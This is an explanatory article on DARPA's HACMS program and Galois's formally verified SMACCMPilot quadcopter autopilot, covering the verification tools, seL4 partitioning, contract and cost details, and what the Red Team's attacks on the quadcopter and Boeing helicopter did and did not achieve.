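# SMACCMPilot and DARPA's HACMS program for formally verified drone software

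## What DARPA paid for and who did the work

SMACCMPilot is open-source autopilot software for small quadcopters, the four-rotor drones that hobbyists fly. The research company Galois wrote it for High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from August 2012 to spring 2017. DARPA wanted vehicle software with mathematical proofs that whole classes of attack would fail. Galois was one of five members of the program's Air Team, which worked under the avionics company Rockwell Collins. The team tried its methods first on a quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

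### Proof, testing and patching

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving, usually with machine checking, that it has stated properties. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. A proof shows only that the software meets its specification, so it doesn't cover anything the specification omits.

A small example shows how formal verification differs from testing. Suppose a drone's radio code copies each incoming message into an array, a row of ten memory slots numbered 0 to 9. The code sets a counter *i* to 0, writes a byte of the message into slot *i*, adds one to *i*, and repeats while *i* is less than the message's length *n*. The specification is that every write lands in a slot from 0 to 9. A tester might send messages of one, five and ten bytes, see nothing wrong and stop. But given an eleven-byte message, the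 code would write the last byte past the end of the array, into memory that belongs to another part of the program.

Someone trying to prove that the code meets the specification finds the problem without sending any messages. The loop guarantees that *i* < *n* at every write, but the proof requires *i* < 10, and nothing in the code connects the two. The proof therefore fails, which shows that the code needs a check to reject any message with *n* > 10. With that check added, the proof goes through. The counter starts at 0 and only goes up, so it is never negative. A write happens only while *i* < *n*, and *n* is at most 10, so *i* is at most 9. This holds for every possible message, including those a tester would not think to try.

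The flaw in the example is a buffer overrun, which Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins called one of the classic security vulnerabilities (Aviation Today, 2016). It can be worse than a crash, because an attacker who chooses the overflowing bytes can sometimes make the machine run them as instructions. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an overview by the three people who managed the program for DARPA, describes a case from 2011. Security researchers made a digital song that played perfectly on a PC but overflowed a buffer in a particular car's CD player, which let them run their own code in the car.

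The usual defence is to test software, ship it and then patch whatever flaws attackers find. Cofer, who led the Air Team's technical papers, calls this "patch and pray" in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, written with Gacek and colleagues. DARPA argued against this approach before the program began, in *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), its slides from a February briefing for bidders. Virus scanners and intrusion detectors look for known weaknesses and can miss new ones, and according to the slides, a third of vulnerabilities were in security software itself. Vehicles are harder to patch because a change may require lengthy re-approval or even a recall.

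The managers acknowledge that a proof holds only if its assumptions hold, and that its guarantee may be weaker than the user needs. The array proof assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully and that the memory chip works. It also does not establish that the message came from the drone's owner. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and excluded attackers with physical access to the vehicle, but it assumed that a remote attacker otherwise knew everything about the system, including its source code.

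### Why DARPA thought the time was right

Fisher and colleagues concede that formal methods had failed for decades to deliver the promised software without exploitable bugs. They argue that this had changed, largely because of better automation, particularly programs called SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula over true-or-false variables and searches for values that make it true. Questions about software can be written as such formulas, with one variable for each relevant bit of memory. For the array, the solver would search for values of *i* and *n* that allow a write and also put *i* above 9. If it shows that none exist, the property holds, and nobody has to write the proof by hand.

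The problem is very hard in the worst case, but solvers had become much better at the cases that come up in practice. Daniel Le Berre and colleagues took the winning solvers from a decade of annual competitions and ran them all on the same 2011-era machine. The best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best of 2011 needed 40 seconds. The managers call this two orders of magnitude, although their own figures give a factor of 25. Because the hardware was the same, this gain came from better algorithms. Faster processors and larger memories brought further gains. Researchers could also use robust public tools by this time, whereas earlier projects had to invent their own first.

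seL4 and CompCert, two finished pieces of software, mattered more than the trends. The managers write that both were "crucial" to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS because they gave some confidence that the program could succeed.

seL4 is a small operating system kernel, the core that has to run with full control of the machine. Its makers at the Australian research centre NICTA (later Data61) proved that its code matches its specification and that it keeps programs isolated from one another. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code, and the correctness proof took about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven more, and the team spent another nine on improving the tools.

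CompCert is a compiler that turns C source code into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy, at the French institute INRIA, proved that those instructions behave as the source code specifies. Without such a proof, proving C code correct doesn't guarantee that the compiled program is correct, because a faulty compiler can introduce bugs. The code and proof together came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years.

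CompCert was also an early example of how a verified system fails. In 2011 John Regehr and colleagues reported 325 bugs that they had found by testing C compilers, including CompCert, on randomly generated programs. CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware, and the proof depended on both being correct. In about six years of processor time, the tests found no case where the part covered by the proof compiled code wrongly. DARPA could probably hope for a similar result, with strong protection in the code a proof covered and the remaining bugs in the unverified code and assumptions around it.

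seL4 required nearly fifty lines of proof per line of code, which ruled out verifying a vehicle's existing software line by line. "We've given up trying to verify legacy code," Kathleen Fisher, the founding program manager, told Signal magazine (Seffers and Ackerman, in *Software Increases Unmanned Craft Survivability*). DARPA asked for new code and for tools to produce it. The bidders' slides described an ideal version in which an engineer would specify the required functions, the safety and security policies and the resource limits, and describe the hardware and surroundings. A tool would then generate both the program and a proof that it met those requirements.

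### How the program ran

Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, presented the plan to bidders on 21 February 2012, and work started that August. HACMS had three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the builders handed their vehicles to a Red Team, professional attackers whom DARPA had hired to break into them. The Red Team had first taken over the vehicles in their original state, which gave the builders a baseline. DARPA told bidders that it would not judge the building teams against each other and did not expect to drop any between phases.

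Each side of the program worked on two vehicles, one open and one restricted. Everyone in HACMS could see and change everything on the open vehicle, so the researchers developed their tools there. People with access to the restricted vehicle then applied the tools to it. The Air Team's open vehicle was a hobbyist quadcopter, at first an ArduCopter, which the team rebuilt as the SMACCMcopter. Its restricted vehicle was the Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that ran proprietary Boeing software. The team rearranged the quadcopter's computers to resemble the helicopter's so that work on one would carry over to the other. On the ground side, SRI, HRL Laboratories with General Motors, Kestrel and several universities began with a robot called the LandShark and an American-built car.

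### The Air Team and its contract

According to Seffers and Ackerman, DARPA assembled the ground group itself from separate bidders, while the air group had a prime contractor and subcontractors. The prime contractor was Rockwell Collins. Rees (2012), in *DARPA Selects Rockwell Collins to Lead Cyber Security Program for UAVs*, reported the selection on 17 September 2012 and gave the contract's length as four and a half years. The team's papers list the contract number as FA8750-12-9-0179. The project was called Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models, or SMACCM, and the autopilot and the quadcopter are both named after it.

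Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a page by the NICTA group that took part, sets out who did what:

- Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota handled "formal integration". They built tools for modelling the whole system and proving properties of the model.
- Galois had flight control. It designed the programming languages Ivory and Tower and rewrote the autopilot in them.
- NICTA supplied the operating systems, seL4 among them.
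- Boeing brought the real-life problems and the helicopter, and its own engineers put the new software on it.

Rockwell Collins led the team that did the drone work, although people sometimes call the team "Galois-led." Nextgov's *Aviation electronics firm nabs DARPA unmanned security contract* (2012) names Rockwell Collins as the leader and Galois as a member, and the headline of Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) also identifies Rockwell Collins as the leader. The University of Minnesota's project entry, *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models*, lists Rockwell Collins as a funder, which fits a subcontract. Galois itself claims only that it "played a key role" in HACMS (Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*). The mistake is easy to make because the project's best-known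 software is Galois's, and Galois staff showed the drone attack on the CBS program *60 Minutes* in 2015. Galois also contributed to the ground side, in a group that HRL Laboratories led.

The Red Team worked under a separate contract, FA8750-12-C-0261, held by Draper Laboratory, a not-for-profit engineering company. It therefore answered to DARPA and was independent of Rockwell Collins and Galois. Draper's subcontractors were Assured Information Security, which tried to break in, and Oxford University, which contributed formal methods for finding flaws (Draper Laboratory's *THE FRACTURE PROJECT* (2017)).

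### What it cost

Draper's award was $7,098,919, dated 3 August 2012, according to *FRACTURE* (2012), SAM Daily's copy of the federal notice. The Rockwell Collins announcement, which World Defense Review reprinted, gives the length of the Air Team's contract and the team's members but no price. DARPA's list of the money it committed in fiscal year 2012 has four entries under HACMS, for Kestrel, the LandShark's maker Black-I Robotics and two support contractors. Rockwell Collins and Galois are not among them, but neither is Draper, whose contract certainly existed by then, so their absence shows little.

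The only published figure for SMACCM comes from a subcontractor, Trustworthy Systems, which describes it as "a joint 18 million USD project" over four and a half years. If that is right, DARPA's contract with Draper, the attackers, was worth about two-fifths as much as the whole Air Team project, though it also covered the ground vehicles and research into new analysis tools. Trustworthy Systems does not divide the $18 million among the five members, and there is no public figure for Galois's share. An equal split would probably be a poor guess, because the members' jobs were so different.

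### The program managers and Galois

John Launchbury succeeded Fisher as manager of HACMS, and Raymond Richards followed him. Launchbury had founded Galois, one of the companies doing the work. He and four others also wrote the 2014 paper that introduced Ivory, the autopilot's language and one of the main tools under test.

DARPA's conflict-of-interest rules required bidders to identify any potential conflict and explain how they would manage it. DARPA would reject, without reviewing its technical merits, any proposal that failed to do so. Those rules did not cover program managers. As far as the open record shows, DARPA has published no recusal or other arrangement for Launchbury's time in that job.

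There is no sign that the overlap steered money to Galois. DARPA chose the Air Team in 2012, when Fisher was in charge, and did not plan to eliminate teams, so a later manager had fewer chances to favour anyone. Draper Laboratory reports that it focused its formal analysis on code written in Ivory and Tower on the program manager's advice, so Galois's work got extra scrutiny. The overlap matters more when reading accounts of the program. Launchbury co-wrote the 2017 overview, which calls the significance of the second phase's results "hard to overstate", and he and his two co-authors were judging a program they had run. DARPA also paid Draper, but to find flaws, so Draper's account deserves more weight where the two differ in tone.

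## How SMACCMPilot was built and what was proved about it

### Replacing the hobby autopilot

The ArduCopter that the Air Team started with ran everything as one program. It had no real-time operating system and no security on its radio link. The code that read the radio shared memory with the code that drove the motors, so a flaw anywhere in the program could give an attacker control of all of it.

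The original chip, an 8-bit processor running at 16 megahertz with 8 kilobytes of working memory, limited what the team could build. In the first six months the team switched to a 32-bit ARM processor. Its clock ran ten times as fast and it had 24 times the memory, according to figures in the 2013 slides by Pike, Hickey and colleagues, *Building a High-Assurance Unpiloted Air Vehicle*, though Fisher and colleagues call it "slightly more powerful". The team also wrote a layer of code that separated the autopilot from the hardware, so that the same autopilot could run on either board.

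The team next divided the program into tasks and ran them on a real-time operating system, which starts each task on schedule. They first used the open-source FreeRTOS, then eChronos, which NICTA wrote for small chips without memory protection. Meanwhile, Galois rewrote the flight control, device drivers and communications. *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs* reports that SMACCMPilot eventually had 30 tasks joined by 47 channels.

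At the end of Phase 1, the quadcopter could keep itself stable and hold its altitude and heading, and its satellite waypoint navigation was about 80% complete. It could also detect an attacker flooding its radio with messages, which the original could not. Fisher and colleagues report about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code for the whole system. Hickey and colleagues count 48,000 lines of generated C for the autopilot application. They also mention that some old code remained, the largest piece being a 10,000-line C++ library that combined sensor readings.

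Phase 2 added a second computer, the mission computer, which ran seL4 and took over the ground link, the encryption and the camera. The flight computer kept the jobs with hard deadlines. A CAN bus, the kind of network that cars use, connected the two computers.

Boeing's helicopter had the same division, but the team replaced much less of its software. The helicopter's mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++, and the team first moved all of it, together with its Linux operating system, onto seL4 unchanged. Boeing's engineers then rewrote selected parts in Ivory. The flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because only the mission computer had contact with the outside world.

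When the operator orders the quadcopter to fly to a new waypoint, the radio gives the mission computer a string of encrypted bytes. One task decrypts the message and checks that it is authentic, and another unpacks it and checks its form. The order then crosses the bus to the flight computer, which works out a course and the thrust needed to follow it, then sets the four motors. Different tools cover different steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

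### Ivory and the incoming bytes

The radio code first stores the bytes in an array, the step where the buffer overrun described earlier occurred. A C compiler will accept a loop that runs past the end of the array, but Galois designed Ivory so that a programmer can't write such a loop.

Ivory is a language embedded in Haskell, a general-purpose programming language with a strict type system, meaning that the compiler checks which kinds of value can go where before the program runs. In practice, Ivory is a Haskell library. The developer writes a Haskell program and runs it on an ordinary computer to produce C code, which a normal C compiler then compiles for the drone. Haskell itself does not run on the drone because it needs too much memory. *Programming Languages for High-Assurance Autonomous Vehicles* (Pike, Hickey and colleagues, 2014) reports that even a trivial Haskell program needs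 about a megabyte, and the flight chip had less than a fifth of that. Embedding the language also saved Galois from writing a parser and a type checker, so the first version took only about six engineer-months.

In Ivory, an array's length is part of its type. An array of ten slots accepts only an index of type `Ix 10`, whose possible values are 0 to 9. If the programmer supplies an index meant for a longer array, the Haskell compiler rejects the program before any C is generated. Ivory also has no loops with a stopping condition chosen by the programmer, such as "repeat while *i* is less than *n*". Instead, an operation called `arrayMap` visits each valid slot. For a ten-slot array, it generates a C loop whose counter runs from 0 to 9, regardless of the length stated in the message. The program might still mishandle an eleven-byte message, perhaps by cutting it short, but it can't write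 the last byte past the end of the array.

Other restrictions in Ivory prevent other memory errors. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and in Ivory it must always point to something, so null pointers don't exist. Ivory also bans arithmetic on pointers, which in C can easily produce a wrong address. It has no heap, the pool from which C programs request memory as they run, so a program can't keep using heap memory after giving it back. Pike and colleagues aimed to restrict programmers just enough to prevent serious mistakes.

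Arithmetic also has a fixed meaning in Ivory, while in C it depends partly on the chip. For example, a program might subtract 250 from 10, both stored as 8-bit numbers, and check whether the result is greater than zero. C normally widens both numbers before subtracting and gets −240, so the check fails. If the programmer forces the result back into eight bits, it wraps around to 16 and the check passes. Galois found a bug of this kind in ArduPilot, the project that ArduCopter came from. Ivory always calculates at the size of the original numbers, so the result is the same on every chip.

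The type system could not practically rule out overflow or division by zero, so the Ivory compiler inserts checks for them into the C code. SMACCMPilot contained about 2,500 checks that the compiler could not simplify away, and Galois had not proved that they would never fail. It tried CBMC, a tool that searches for program runs that fail a check, but the autopilot grew too large for it, and some checks depended on sensor input. Developers must choose what happens when a check fails, and one option is to do nothing.

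The autopilot's safety therefore came mainly from the rules of the Ivory language, which exclude memory errors from every program without a separate proof for each one. This approach depends heavily on the compiler being correct. Hickey and colleagues wrote that a formal proof of the compiler was still in progress and conceded that Ivory offered less assurance than a verified toolchain such as CompCert. However, the compiler was only about 6,000 lines of Haskell, and they could inspect and test it.

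### Tower and the architecture model

After the mission software decrypts the order, it has to pass the order to the next task. The code that starts tasks, sets up queues and locks shared data is called glue code. Galois first wrote this code by hand in C, so it lacked Ivory's protection and Galois had to rewrite it for each operating system.

Tower, a second language built on top of Ivory, generates the glue code. The developer specifies the tasks, when each one runs, the channels between them, and the type of message each channel carries. In Galois's small example, one task runs every 100 milliseconds and sends a true-or-false value, and another uses that value to switch a light on or off. Tower turns the description into Ivory code, so the glue code follows the same memory rules as everything else. If a developer connects a channel to a task that expects a different type of message, the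 type checker reports an error.

Tower also uses the same description to generate a model of the system in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), an industry standard for describing tasks, processors and their connections. A correct analysis of a hand-drawn design can still be wrong about the software if the two differ. Tower reduces that risk by generating the model and the glue code from one source.

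The flight computer depended heavily on memory safety because its chip lacked the hardware an operating system needs to keep one task out of another's memory. A stray write in the remaining C++ library could in principle have changed a motor command, however carefully Galois had written the surrounding Ivory code.

### Resolute, AGREE and the route to the motors

Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built a tool called Resolute that can check the AADL model for any route that would let an attacker skip the decryption step and send orders straight to the motors. Resolute produces assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as intended. Engineers traditionally write these documents by hand, and they go out of date when the design changes. Resolute regenerates them from the current model.

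Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014) demonstrate Resolute on a simplified model of the quadcopter, using the claim that the motor controller receives only messages that have passed through decryption, apart from sensor data. Resolute starts at the motor controller and works backwards. For each incoming connection that doesn't carry sensor data, it checks that nothing can alter the messages on the way, and that the sender is either the decryption task or a task that itself receives only decrypted messages. It follows the waypoint order back through navigation and command handling to decryption, and the claim holds.

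They then added a safety pilot's radio controller, which could send commands to the navigation task without decryption. With the same rules, Resolute reported that the claim had failed and showed the connection responsible. The test was realistic, since Galois's diagram of the actual autopilot includes a safety pilot's radio. Gacek and colleagues later proved the claim for the full model, which had seven times as many software components, but they don't say how that model treated the safety pilot's input.

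Resolute does not check whether its rules are sensible. Under one rule, a program's memory counts as protected if the model labels its operating system "seL4". This is a reasonable way to bring in a proof done elsewhere, but it depends on the label being right and on the rule's author understanding what seL4 guarantees. Gacek and colleagues say experts still have to review the argument. The strength of the encryption also needs its own evidence, because tracing a message's route can't rule out that an attacker could forge a message that decrypts properly.

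Resolute's argument about the route does not show whether each task handles the order correctly. The same two groups built the Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment, or AGREE, to address this. A developer gives each component a contract that states assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. AGREE then tries to prove that the contracts, with the components connected as in the model, imply the guarantee wanted for the whole system.

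*Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2016) uses a small example with three components. Component A receives a number below 10 and guarantees an output less than twice its input. B takes A's output, assumes that it is below 20, and guarantees an output less than its input plus 15. C adds the outputs of A and B, and the goal is to prove that the total is always below 50. If all the values are whole numbers, A's input is at most 9 and its output at most 17, so B's assumption holds. B's output is then at most 31 and the total at most 48. The proof needs only the components' contracts, which are these assumptions and guarantees, so AGREE can handle large systems one layer at a time. With fractions the guarantee would fail, because an input of 9.9 allows 19.7 from A and 34.6 from B, a total of 54.3. When AGREE can't prove a guarantee, it reports a counterexample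 of this kind.

The helicopter followed a protocol for sharing control between ground stations. One station might have authority to set waypoints while another could only point the camera. The team used AGREE to check, on the model, that the helicopter would not act on a waypoint order from a station without the authority to send it.

An AGREE proof stops at the lowest-level components, such as individual tasks, and assumes that they meet their contracts. Developers have to check the code against those contracts separately, and Cofer and colleagues allow testing as one option. But Liu, Backes and colleagues (2016) point out in *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* that tests and code reviews are not exhaustive, and that a mistake at this level can invalidate the proof for the whole system. Their solution was to translate the contracts automatically into Simulink,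 a graphical engineering tool, and check them there. That didn't help with SMACCMPilot, which Galois had written in Ivory, and Rockwell Collins was still working on a version for C in 2016.

A component's contract can also guarantee something that no program could do, in which case AGREE may prove system properties that no real system could have. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015), a paper from the AGREE project, reports that this had produced incorrect proofs in industry and the classroom. Engineers trying to make a proof succeed sometimes changed a component's requirements until nobody could implement them. The project added an analysis to look for such contracts.

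### seL4 and the final build

The mission computer that handled the waypoint order also ran unverified software. The team had added this software deliberately in Phase 2, because a real aircraft will nearly always carry some older or commercial code. A camera application ran on Linux in one partition, a compartment whose software can reach other compartments only through permitted channels. The security-critical software, including everything that communicated with the ground station, ran outside that partition.

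seL4 keeps the two apart, and its proofs are the strongest on the vehicle. The kernel's correctness proof extends to the binary code that the processor runs, so it doesn't depend on the C compiler being correct. The isolation proofs cover both integrity and confidentiality: software in one partition can't alter or read another's data without permission. Even an attacker in full control of Linux could not use it to rewrite the order, provided that the team had set up the permissions correctly. This protection cost little speed. Passing a message through seL4 took 227 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable kernel without a proof.

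The permissions came from the Trusted Build tool, which turned the AADL model into software ready to load onto the vehicle. It generated the operating system's configuration, the task priorities and schedules, and more of the glue code. It supported seL4, eChronos, VxWorks and Linux. Generating all this from the model avoided the errors people make when copying a design by hand.

The team had verified the code that Trusted Build used for communication between seL4 components, but most of the tool had no proof. This was a weak point in the system's assurance, which otherwise looked very strong. If the tool had mistakenly opened a channel between Linux and the decryption task, seL4 would have enforced that layout and allowed the two to communicate.

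The flight computer ran eChronos, an operating system whose developers had used model checking to prove certain properties of its code. Those proofs covered less than seL4's full correctness proof. The course and thrust calculations ran as memory-safe Ivory code, but memory safety does not ensure that an aircraft flies to the right place. Pike and colleagues wrote in October 2013 that they had not "verified controllers", meaning the algorithms that fly the aircraft. The program's managers report correctness proofs for two later pieces of the helicopter's software, the geofence meant to keep it inside a permitted area and the code that decided whether it was on the ground. The team relied on flight tests to check handling in general, and the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference with the new software.

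### The three properties and their assumptions

Fisher and colleagues state that the Air Team proved three properties of the whole quadcopter in Phase 1:

- The SMACCMcopter is memory safe.
- It drops any message that is unauthenticated or malformed.
- The motor controller eventually acts on any authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter.

The first claim is stronger than Galois's own account supports. Hickey and colleagues claimed memory safety for code generated from Ivory, but that claim relied on a compiler they had not yet proved correct, and the autopilot still contained the C++ library. By Phase 3, the first claim was closer to accurate. According to Cofer and colleagues, the new technologies then made up the entire SMACCMcopter.

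The second property depends on several kinds of evidence. For the waypoint order, Resolute's argument shows that the only route to the motors goes through decryption, but the property also depends on the encryption stopping forgeries. Pike and colleagues still listed architectural properties as unproved in their October 2013 slides. The team delivered the vehicle to the Red Team 16 months into the program, around the end of that year, so the work on these properties must have come late in the phase.

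It is less clear how the team proved the third property, because neither the managers' overview nor the team's 2018 paper identifies the method. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and according to *Compositional Formal Analysis Based on Conventional Engineering Models* (2020), AGREE could not reason about conditions over infinite time. A guarantee with no deadline is also fairly weak for an aircraft, since an order to avoid a building is useless if the drone carries it out a minute late. The team's own stricter requirement was that the drone carry out authorised orders "in a timely fashion".

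All three properties rest on the program's general assumptions that the hardware works and that attackers have no physical access. For example, the proofs do not cover a fault in which the bus between the two computers corrupts the waypoint order. Cofer and colleagues also assume that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, because they thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate operator could do with a military drone. They therefore assume that an attacker who takes over that user's identity gets the same power, and they saw no straightforward defence against this.

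The other assumption is that nobody can prevent radio jamming. An attacker can always drown out the signal or flood the receiver, so the third property covers only messages that arrive. The designers can still specify how the drone should behave when it loses contact. They drew requirements like this partly from public catalogues of known attacks and software weaknesses, which were a good starting point but couldn't guarantee a complete list.

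### What "formally verified flight software" means

The people involved sometimes described the result in much broader terms. Aviation Today quoted Cofer telling reporters that the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". Galois' *HACMS* page called the drone "hack-proof", in its own quotation marks, and then made the narrower claim that the generated C code was memory safe. The wording in the team's 2018 paper, "provably secure against many classes of cyber-attack", is closer to the evidence.

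For SMACCMPilot, "formally verified flight software" means an autopilot written mostly in Ivory, a language that excludes memory errors, with machine-checked arguments about how its parts connect. On the finished quadcopter, the autopilot ran alongside a mission computer whose kernel had a full correctness proof. Nobody proved that all of the autopilot's code does what a pilot would want. The guarantees also depended on an Ivory compiler that had not been proved correct, a mostly unverified build tool, and whatever testing supported the lowest-level contracts.

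## What the Red Team could and could not do

Assured Information Security made most of the Red Team's break-in attempts. According to Draper Laboratory, the testers read the manuals and design documents, operated the vehicle as an ordinary user would, and guessed where its designers might have taken shortcuts to meet a deadline. They then took the software and hardware apart, starting with those places, and wrote a test for each suspected flaw to see whether it did any harm.

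Cofer and colleagues call the testers "friendly adversaries". The Air Team gave them its models, analysis results and source code, and they told the Air Team about the problems they found so that it could fix them in the next version. Draper reports that this process removed many flaws from the final vehicles. Formal methods therefore don't fully explain how well those vehicles held up, because professional attackers had also spent years helping to repair them.

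### The original vehicles

The Red Team first attacked the vehicles while they still ran their original software. Fisher and colleagues write that the team had six weeks of unrestricted access, including to source code and documentation. Fisher had earlier told Seffers and Ackerman that the team took over all four vehicles and spent one month on each, which was "not a particularly significant level of effort".

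The testers took over the quadcopter in flight by connecting to it, telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer cared more about making sure someone could always control the drone than about keeping strangers out.

Boeing's engineers were confident that their helicopter was immune to cyber-attack, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*. The Red Team compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory problems involving third-party components, then reached the flight computer. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere they chose.

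The builders used the list of flaws to decide where to concentrate their verification. The program ruled some of the flaws out of scope, which affected what the later tests could show.

### Phase 1: attacks by radio

Sixteen months into the program, the Red Team received the rebuilt quadcopter. It again had six weeks and all the source code and design documents. Its task was to disrupt the drone wirelessly, but it failed to break in. Fisher and colleagues quote a penetration testing expert at DARPA who said the drone was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

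The Red Team's failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists, but it was a fairly demanding test because the attackers could read the code. They could also look for mistakes that a proof would not cover because no one had thought to rule them out in a specification.

### Phase 2: an attacker already on board

The Phase 2 vehicles ran ordinary Linux software in one partition of the mission computer. Trustworthy Systems says the quadcopter was demonstrated with this setup in August 2015 and describes the Linux partition as a target for the Red Team. The Red Team had six weeks and full knowledge of the system, and attacked both the quadcopter and the helicopter, but could not break in remotely.

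DARPA also gave the Red Team root access (full administrator rights) inside the Linux partition, so they could install and run any program there. This part of the test examined how much further an attacker could get after breaking into the camera software. Fisher and colleagues report that the testers could neither escape from the partition nor disrupt the vehicle's operation. The testers then attacked the quadcopter in flight from inside the partition. They destroyed the camera application, but the drone kept all the functions it needed to fly.

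seL4's proofs had predicted this result, but they depended on permissions set by the mostly unverified Trusted Build tool, so the test gave useful evidence about a part of the system that the mathematics did not fully cover. It was less informative about secrecy. Klein and colleagues note that seL4's proofs exclude timing channels, in which one program learns about another by measuring how long things take. The published accounts of Phase 2 cover escape and disruption, and don't mention whether the testers looked for leaks of this kind.

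### Phase 3: a USB device and a hostile camera

In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew itself around the nearby hills. A safety pilot sat on board without touching the controls. During the flight, malicious software attacked the mission computer from two places.

One attack began with a compromised maintenance device plugged into the USB socket that the helicopter used for recording flight data. With the old software, a virus from the device spread from the data recorder to the camera controls and made the camera stow itself. This could end a mission because the helicopter can use its camera for guidance, such as when circling a point on the ground. In the rebuilt version, the virus got no further than the data recorder. Cofer told Aviation Today that the recorder and the camera each had a partition with its own copy of Linux.

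The other attack simulated a supplier delivering a camera with malicious software already installed. The software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into simulated restricted airspace, but this attack also failed. Both tests went beyond the remote attacks that HACMS had started with.

The team gave a similar demonstration with the quadcopter. On an unprotected version, attackers entered through the camera software, replaced the encryption keys and took control from their own ground station. On the final version, the same attack could interrupt the camera but couldn't reach the flight controls or the keys.

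These were demonstrations of prepared attacks that had worked on the old software. They show that the partitions stopped those attacks on real aircraft, but they are weaker evidence about unknown attacks than six weeks of free searching. DARPA describes the helicopter flight as a repeat of the original remote takeover with two test pilots on board, whereas Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot and attacks that started inside the aircraft. DARPA may have combined several flights into one account.

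### The DEF CON challenge

On 6 August 2021 DARPA brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to attack it. Raymond Richards told Air Force Magazine that nobody succeeded (*DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*). DARPA had disabled the drone so that it couldn't fly, partly to comply with safety rules. Cofer explained that participants could do anything to the camera software, including crashing the whole Linux partition, which the ground station could restart remotely.

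Gernot Heiser (2021), whose group built seL4, announced that its "verified security enforcement defeated the hackers comprehensively". Neither Heiser nor the magazine reports how many people tried, how long they had or how much of the code they had studied. Without those details, the challenge adds little to the Phase 2 result, in which paid professionals started from the same kind of foothold and had six weeks and all the source code.

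### "Hack-proof"

After describing the helicopter flight, DARPA writes, "To this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked." It also argues more generally that a proof that software does what it should, and nothing it shouldn't, "implies someone cannot hack it".

In its announcement of the program's DARPA award, Galois calls SMACCMPilot "a hack-proof flight controller". Its earlier project page had more cautiously described the autopilot as "alpha-quality software", meaning an early version still under development. News outlets also used the term "hack-proof", as in Fox News' headline *DARPA unveils hack proof drone*, but in that article Fisher claimed only that the software was "mathematically proven to be invulnerable to large classes of attack". Trustworthy Systems uses the more modest term "highly hack-resilient".

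### What Draper found in the final vehicles

Draper's public final report, from September 2017, covers both the air and the ground vehicles and supports much of the praise. The Red Team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the formally verified components it assessed in the last phase. Draper writes that the vehicles resisted most forms of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems", even though they were research prototypes.

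It also reports that the final vehicles still had vulnerabilities. Some came from specifications that did not capture what people wanted. One aircraft violated its geofence. The testers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking poorly.

Draper does not publish the numbers for the braking error, but an invented example shows how it could get past a proof. Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and its designers assume that the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 10 metres. The designers specify that the vehicle must brake fully whenever an obstacle is 10 metres away, and they prove that the code always does so. If the real brakes are only half as strong, the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres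 per second, even though the code meets its specification.

Other problems came from people misusing the tools. Draper found that non-experts could not always tell what a tool was meant for or what it had verified, so they might believe they had guarantees they didn't have. The public report doesn't name the tools. Resolute's rule about memory protection relies on a label in the model, which seems like something an inexperienced user could misread.

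The worst results were in communications security. For nearly every critical weakness the Red Team had found in the original vehicles' communications, it found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the final vehicles, after four and a half years of work.

Draper considered the result unsurprising because HACMS had ruled many aspects of communications security out of scope early on. None of the tools' makers claimed to provide proven cryptographic protection. Klein and colleagues likewise assume strong, correctly implemented cryptography in their analysis of the quadcopter. This is a fair defence of the tools, which did what their makers had promised, but it doesn't help a drone's owner against a real attacker, who can choose a method that the program had excluded.

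### A replayed message and two blinking lights

Draper's analysts found one communications flaw in SMACCMPilot itself. Some components in an early version were open to replay attacks, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later, without needing to decrypt it.

Suppose an attacker records an operator's encrypted order to fly to a waypoint and transmits it again an hour later. The drone decrypts it with the right key and gets a well-formed command. Ivory ensures that every byte is written to a valid memory location, and the order takes the approved route through decryption to the motors. The drone can still fly to the old waypoint without violating any of these guarantees. The usual remedy is to number the messages and reject any number that the drone has already accepted. Authentication alone doesn't show that a message is new, so the specification has to require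 this check.

The analysts noticed the flaw while studying the code to model it. They then showed that their software could also find it, both in a model they had written by hand and in one extracted automatically from the C code. Draper does not date the discovery, so it is unclear whether the quadcopter that withstood the Phase 1 attacks had the flaw.

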